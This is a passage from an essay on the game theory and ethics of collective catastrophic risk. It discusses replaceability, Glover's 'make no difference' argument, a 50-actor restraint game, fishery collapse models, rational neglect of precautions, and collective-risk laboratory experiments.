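80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, later became more cautious and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having presented the argument too simply. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Any replacement usually leaves another job, which has further effects that are hard to trace. And if half of the harm would have happened anyway, a person who takes the job still causes the other half.

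The same applies to p. Suppose a laboratory gives up a dangerous line of work, and there is a 60 per cent chance that another laboratory takes it up instead. If the replacement is equally careful, restraint removes 40 per cent of p on average. If the replacement is three times as risky, restraint raises the total risk by 80 per cent of p on average, and the first laboratory should have continued. But a laboratory can easily believe that it is safer than its replacement would be, so it needs evidence about who that replacement would be.

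One actor's restraint can also delay a disaster that another will eventually cause. Suppose ten laboratories know how to make a lethal organism, and each would publish the method after ten years on average. The first publication would then come after about a year on average. If one laboratory never publishes, the average wait rises to 1.1 years, a delay of about six weeks. If there were only two laboratories, the same decision would add five years. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that there is no point in a lone attempt to cooperate when everyone else is certain to cause the harm regardless. That is right if the others would cause the same harm at the same time, but it does not follow if they are only certain to cause it eventually.

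The excuse that someone else would do it anyway seems to influence people even when nobody has checked whether it is true. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do the same thing in their place, but only where no social norm condemned the action. A shared view that some experiments are unacceptable may therefore restrain people who could otherwise talk themselves into going ahead.

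### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He defends the view that only consequences matter, so he accepts that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he thinks people are too quick to conclude that their acts make no difference.

In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, they return and each take one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed nobody. But the villagers have lost their lunches again. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for their share of it, even if that share is too small to notice.

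Small chances of disaster are easier to judge than Glover's beans, because they add up whether or not anyone can perceive them. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, an actor with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing it each year (p) adds eight million expected deaths a year. If 49 other actors are equally dangerous, its restraint still prevents about 7.6 million expected deaths in the first year, slightly fewer because one of the others might have caused the disaster anyway. Removing 0.1 percentage points looks trivial beside a total annual risk (h) of nearly 5 per cent, an effect that Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover, calls a size illusion.

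Glover looks for side effects in cases like George's. A chemist who refuses the job could do useful research instead, and the other candidates may care less about whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. Taking the job and deliberately working slowly would require constant deceit, which might spread to other parts of life. Glover admits that these considerations don't always settle the matter, since an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence and badly need the salary.

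He is also wary of asking "what if everyone did that?" A state that asked this about nuclear weapons, and ignored how its rivals would react, might disarm alone and be destroyed. The question is useful only if other states might do the same.

Fairness gives another reason for restraint. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car uphill, because the others must then push harder, but not unfair to skip an election that one's party will win anyway. According to Pomona College's notes, however, people who care about fairness may object to shirking even when it burdens nobody. Both views can treat it as unfair for an actor to continue an activity that endangers everyone for its own benefit, since this leaves the others less safe.

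### A game with fifty actors

Even actors who know that their restraint would lower the risk may not want to pay for it. Suppose that 50 actors each receive a benefit worth 1 a year until a disaster ends it. Each can take up a dangerous activity that adds 0.05 a year to its own benefit and 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster for everyone. There is no other risk, r is 1 per cent, and each actor cares only about itself. If k actors are active, an actor's prospects are worth

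its yearly benefit / (0.01 + 0.001k)

An active actor gets a benefit of 1.05, and one that holds back gets 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how each actor's best choice depends on the others.

| Other actors already active | Value of holding back | Value of joining them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95.5 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| 49 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

If nobody is active, everyone gets 100, and an actor that joins alone drops to 95.5. Restraint by all 50 is therefore an equilibrium. But if everyone is active, each gets 17.5, and an actor that stops alone drops to 16.9, so activity by all 50 is also an equilibrium. An actor does better by joining when more than ten others are active.

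With m others active, joining raises an actor's benefit by a fraction g and raises the combined rate from r + mp to r + (m + 1)p. It pays if

g > p / (r + mp)

The right-hand side falls as m rises because the actor's future is already worth little when many others are dangerous, so the actor loses less by making that future slightly more dangerous.

When each actor's restraint depends on the others, expecting a disaster can make it rational for each to live for the present. If every actor expects the rest to be active, they all join in, and h, the yearly chance of a disaster, rises from zero to about 5 per cent. A disaster then takes about twenty years to happen on average, and the expectation has helped to cause it. If the same actors, with the same preferences, had all expected restraint, they would have stayed safe from this activity indefinitely.

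The expected disaster can be unrelated to the activity. Suppose the actors believe there is a separate, fixed 2 per cent yearly risk, perhaps from an asteroid. They would then discount the future at 3 per cent even if nobody were active, and joining would be worthwhile whenever the private gain was above 0.033. Since the gain is 0.05, they would all join. If they were wrong about the asteroid, they would have created a 5 per cent risk by responding to one that didn't exist.

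However, a vague fear that others may be active does not justify joining them. An actor might think that either all of the others are active or none are. By joining, it gains about 0.55 if they all are and loses about 4.5 if none are, so it should join only if it is at least 89 per cent confident that they are all active. The temptation to join is weak because an actor in the bad equilibrium has little left to gain.

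Joining is also rational only for an actor that ignores everyone else. When all 50 are active, one that stops loses 0.55, but the other 49 gain about 14.5 between them because the disaster will probably come later. An actor that cared about the others even a twentieth as much as about itself would stop. So in this game, a well-meaning actor can't justify joining by saying that restraint achieves nothing.

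### Escaping from the bad equilibrium

A small group can gain by stopping together, even if everyone else continues. If three of the 50 actors stop, each of the three gets 17.54, slightly more than the 17.5 they had before. They would need a binding agreement, because each would do even better by breaking it. Once 40 have stopped, the remaining ten would each gain by stopping too, and restraint no longer needs enforcement.

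Glover calls this kind of feedback a spiral. His examples include a small party whose votes persuade other people that it can win, and a currency that people stop buying because others have stopped. In the game, one actor's choice has the largest effect when about ten others are active, since it may decide whether the rest move towards 100 each or 17.5 each. When 49 others are active, a single withdrawal doesn't start a spiral by itself. It might still show the others that restraint is possible, but the game leaves out this effect because its actors already know everything about one another.

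The good equilibrium disappears if the private gain g is above 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, because an actor then does better by joining even when nobody else is active. Suppose the activity adds 0.12 to an actor's benefit instead of 0.05. An actor that joins alone now gets 101.8, more than the 100 it gets by holding back, and joining is still the better choice however many others join. They all join and end up with 18.7 each, although each would get 100 if they all held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

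The 50 actors would do better by all joining, despite the risk, only if the activity added more than 5 a year, making each active actor's benefit at least six times as large. If the gain is between 0.1 and 5, selfish actors wreck a future that they would jointly choose to protect. If the gain is below about 0.017, nobody should join even when everyone else has.

Impatience has a similar effect to a larger gain. If r is 5 per cent and the gain stays at its original 0.05, each actor gets 20 if all hold back, but an actor that joins alone gets 20.6. Political leaders who care mainly about the next few years may therefore be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma that longer-lived institutions would avoid.

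Actors can still restrain themselves in a prisoner's dilemma if they can respond to one another. Suppose they all promise to hold back as long as everyone else does, and to become active if they discover a cheat. With a gain of 0.12, cheating would benefit the cheat only if it stayed hidden for about 350 years. The threat is a strong deterrent in theory, but carrying it out would leave the others much worse off than forgiving the cheat. If they mistook an innocent act for cheating, keeping their promise would itself lead to the bad outcome.

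The game also assumes that holding back doesn't make an actor more vulnerable to the others. A state that disarms alone may invite an attack, so it could lose more than 0.55 by holding back. A newcomer might also take up the activity whenever an existing actor dropped it. If that always happened, an actor that held back would give up its private gain without reducing the risk.

### Grabbing and caution when a resource may collapse

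Economists have studied related games about shared resources such as fisheries. Overfishing is already a problem there, because whoever catches a fish keeps all the money while everyone bears the loss to the stock. The threat of collapse can make overfishing better or worse. In a 2014 model by Hiroaki Sakamoto, summarised by Nkuiya and Diekert, users grab what they can when they are unlikely to avoid a catastrophe, but cooperate more when they may be able to avoid it. Even a single manager might harvest either more or less when facing a risk of collapse that they can influence, and Sakamoto finds that competition amplifies the effect in both directions.

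Step 6 of the argument for living for the present recommends the grabbing as a policy, although it looks like a description of it. Sakamoto's users grab because they distrust one another, and a government that persuaded them that they could still save the stock might get them to fish less without changing their preferences.

A risk that people can affect can also help them form agreements. In many models of treaties, only a few countries sign, because each would rather benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Nkuiya and Diekert report that in a 2016 fishery model by Steve Miller and Bruno Nkuiya, coalitions are larger, and sometimes include everyone, when fishing raises the risk of a collapse. A country that leaves such a coalition endangers its own future catch, so leaving is less attractive. It would not have this reason to stay if no one could affect the risk.

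Florian Diekert's 2017 paper *Threatening Thresholds?* considers users who know that a resource will collapse if their total use exceeds some limit. They don't know the limit, but they know that their current use is safe. Suppose ten users share a safe total of 60 equally, and the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. A user who takes one more unit each year has a 2.5 per cent chance of destroying the resource, and will otherwise get 7 a year instead of 6. That averages about 6.8, so the risk seems worth taking. If they already share a safe total of 95, one more unit has a 20 per cent chance of causing a collapse and lowers the user's average from 9.5 to 8.4, so the users do better to leave things as they are.

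In Diekert's model, users who have a valuable safe level can coordinate on staying there, which is also the best outcome for the group. The less valuable that level is, the more they experiment with going beyond it, and if it is low enough, the only equilibrium is to use up the resource at once. Poor prospects encourage users to take more now for the same reason as in the 50-actor game.

When disaster depends on crossing a fixed limit, a level of use that has proved harmless stays harmless, and the risk disappears if nobody takes more. Accidental war, however, is a risk every year, and a state that has kept missiles on alert for a year without an accident may still have one the next. Diekert's result is therefore more encouraging about dangers such as draining an aquifer than about nuclear weapons.

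### Why people rationally neglect precautions

An actor chooses both whether to take part and how carefully to behave. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that many accidents result from decisions that were rational for the people who made them.

In one of Benoît and Dubra's models, people check a system for faults, and an accident happens only if everyone misses one. Being careful takes effort from each person but protects them all. As the number of checkers rises, each relies more on the others and takes less care. Rules that require a second person's approval may therefore add less safety than the usual calculation suggests, because it assumes that each person stays as careful as they would be alone. Benoît and Dubra cite an experiment in a simulated cockpit in which two-person crews noticed essentially no more irregularities than one-person crews.

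The volunteer's dilemma is an extreme case. One volunteer is enough to prevent a disaster. A volunteer loses 1 point, and everyone loses 100 if the disaster happens. A person acting alone always volunteers. When several people choose at the same time without talking, in the symmetric equilibrium each volunteers with some probability. The chance that nobody volunteers is 0.01 per cent with two people and about 0.6 per cent with ten, and it approaches 1 per cent as the group grows.

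Extra safeguards can still help. In another of Benoît and Dubra's examples, the chance that everyone misses a fault falls from 25 per cent with one checker to about 1.7 per cent with five, and then rises only slightly as more join. If even a careless checker catches some faults, a large enough group will catch nearly all of them. Giving one person clear responsibility for each check may remove much of the remaining problem.

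Long periods without accidents also make people less careful. The space shuttle had launched successfully 24 times before *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, and estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure ranged from one in 100 to one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the explosion, found that engineers often treated a risk as acceptable because earlier flights had survived it. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, a rate much closer to the pessimistic estimate.

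Lowering an estimate after a safe period is reasonable, but people with little background knowledge may lower it too far. Suppose an expert and an operator both put the chance of an accident at 1 per cent per flight. The expert has knowledge equivalent to seeing 1,000 flights with ten accidents, and the operator has knowledge equivalent to seeing 100 flights with one. After 100 more flights without an accident, the expert's estimate falls to 0.9 per cent and the operator's to 0.5 per cent. The operator has made no error in reasoning, but may now take about half as much care as the expert would advise.

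Politicians have a further reason to neglect unlikely disasters. According to Benoît and Dubra, the historical record gave a 2.4 per cent chance that a hurricane of the highest category would strike the New Orleans area in any four-year period. An official who spent heavily on levees would probably leave office before such a hurricane struck, and voters might conclude that the official had misjudged the danger. Neglecting the levees would therefore probably look wise, even though it was a bad risk for the city. The same temptation applies when the yearly chance of disaster is 1 per cent, because the chance over a four-year term is still only about 4 per cent.

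These people neglect precautions because they expect someone else to take them, because nothing has gone wrong yet, or because voters are unlikely to reward them for acting. They can do this without believing that disaster is unavoidable, so telling them that the risk can be reduced would not be enough to change their behaviour.

### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on what they called the collective-risk social dilemma. They divided students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. The money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about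 climate change, so nobody got it back.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected payoff each if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 | Average collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 | €118 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 | €73 |

A player in a group that shared the cost equally would pay €20 and keep €20. At a risk of 90 per cent, this is five times the expected result of paying nothing, yet half of the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Players who faced this risk paid more than those who faced a smaller one, so expecting a very probable disaster did not make them give up.

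The failures at 10 per cent are less worrying than they look, because the groups had no financial reason to reach the target. If nobody had paid, each member would have kept €36 on average. Their mistake was to pay anything, since they gave about €12 each, missed the target, and were left with an expected €25. At 50 per cent, sharing the cost and paying nothing were worth the same on average, so the failures at 90 per cent are the only ones where people missed out on something clearly worth having.

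Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues repeated the game in 2011 with a 50 per cent risk, but had a computer make the payments for the first three rounds. Five of ten groups reached the target when the players had equal amounts left after those rounds, but only two of ten did when half of the players were richer. When players could announce how much they intended to give, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups reached the target, although the announcements were not binding. Equal groups may have succeeded more often than the groups in Milinski's experiment because the automatic payments put everyone on course for the target. The difference could also be partly chance, since there were only ten groups of each kind.

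Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people act when they don't know how much restraint is enough. In their 2012 experiment, each player in a group of ten had ten chips worth 10 cents and ten worth €1. Every chip a player gave up paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group gave up fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15. When the players knew the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, nearly all the groups gave up fewer than 100, which made the loss certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference when the threshold was known.

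The payoffs explain why. If a group is about to give exactly 150 chips and needs all of them, a player who takes back a €1 chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. To the player who gives it, that chip is worth 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip pays. Because giving it costs the player €1 but is worth €2 to the group, uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

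With these payoffs, giving the last €1 chip would be worthwhile for a player if the threshold lay within a range narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

The risk of accidental war is closer to the uncertain threshold, since no one knows of a number of warheads below which the world is safe. But restraint can still be rational under this kind of uncertainty. In the 50-actor game, the risk also rises a little with each active actor, and restraint by everyone is still an equilibrium as long as the private gain is below 0.1. Restraint is rational for an actor when its own share of the extra safety is worth more than what it gives up.

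Laboratory games are good for testing how a change in the rules affects behaviour, because everything else stays the same, but they are much less useful for estimating how often governments would succeed. The players were mostly students who risked a few tens of euros that the experimenters had given them, and they knew the odds and the rules exactly. Governments argue about both, answer to voters and generals, and may have decades to learn whether their rivals keep promises. The players also caused the loss by paying too little, not through accidents, so the experiments do not measure how carefully people handle something dangerous. Nor could the experiments ethically expose players to a real disaster.

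Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 that tested future benefits more directly. Groups of six again tried to collect €120. If a group succeeded, each member would receive a further €45, and if it failed, they would very probably lose that money. When the experimenters promised to pay the €45 the next day, seven of ten groups succeeded. When payment would come seven weeks later, four of eleven did. When the money would instead go towards planting oak trees, mainly for the benefit of future generations, none of the eleven groups reached the target. Planting trees changed who benefited as well as when, so the last result may reflect a lack of concern for strangers more than impatience. The seven-week delay changed only the date, and it still seems to have made groups less willing to pay, though there were too few groups to be sure.
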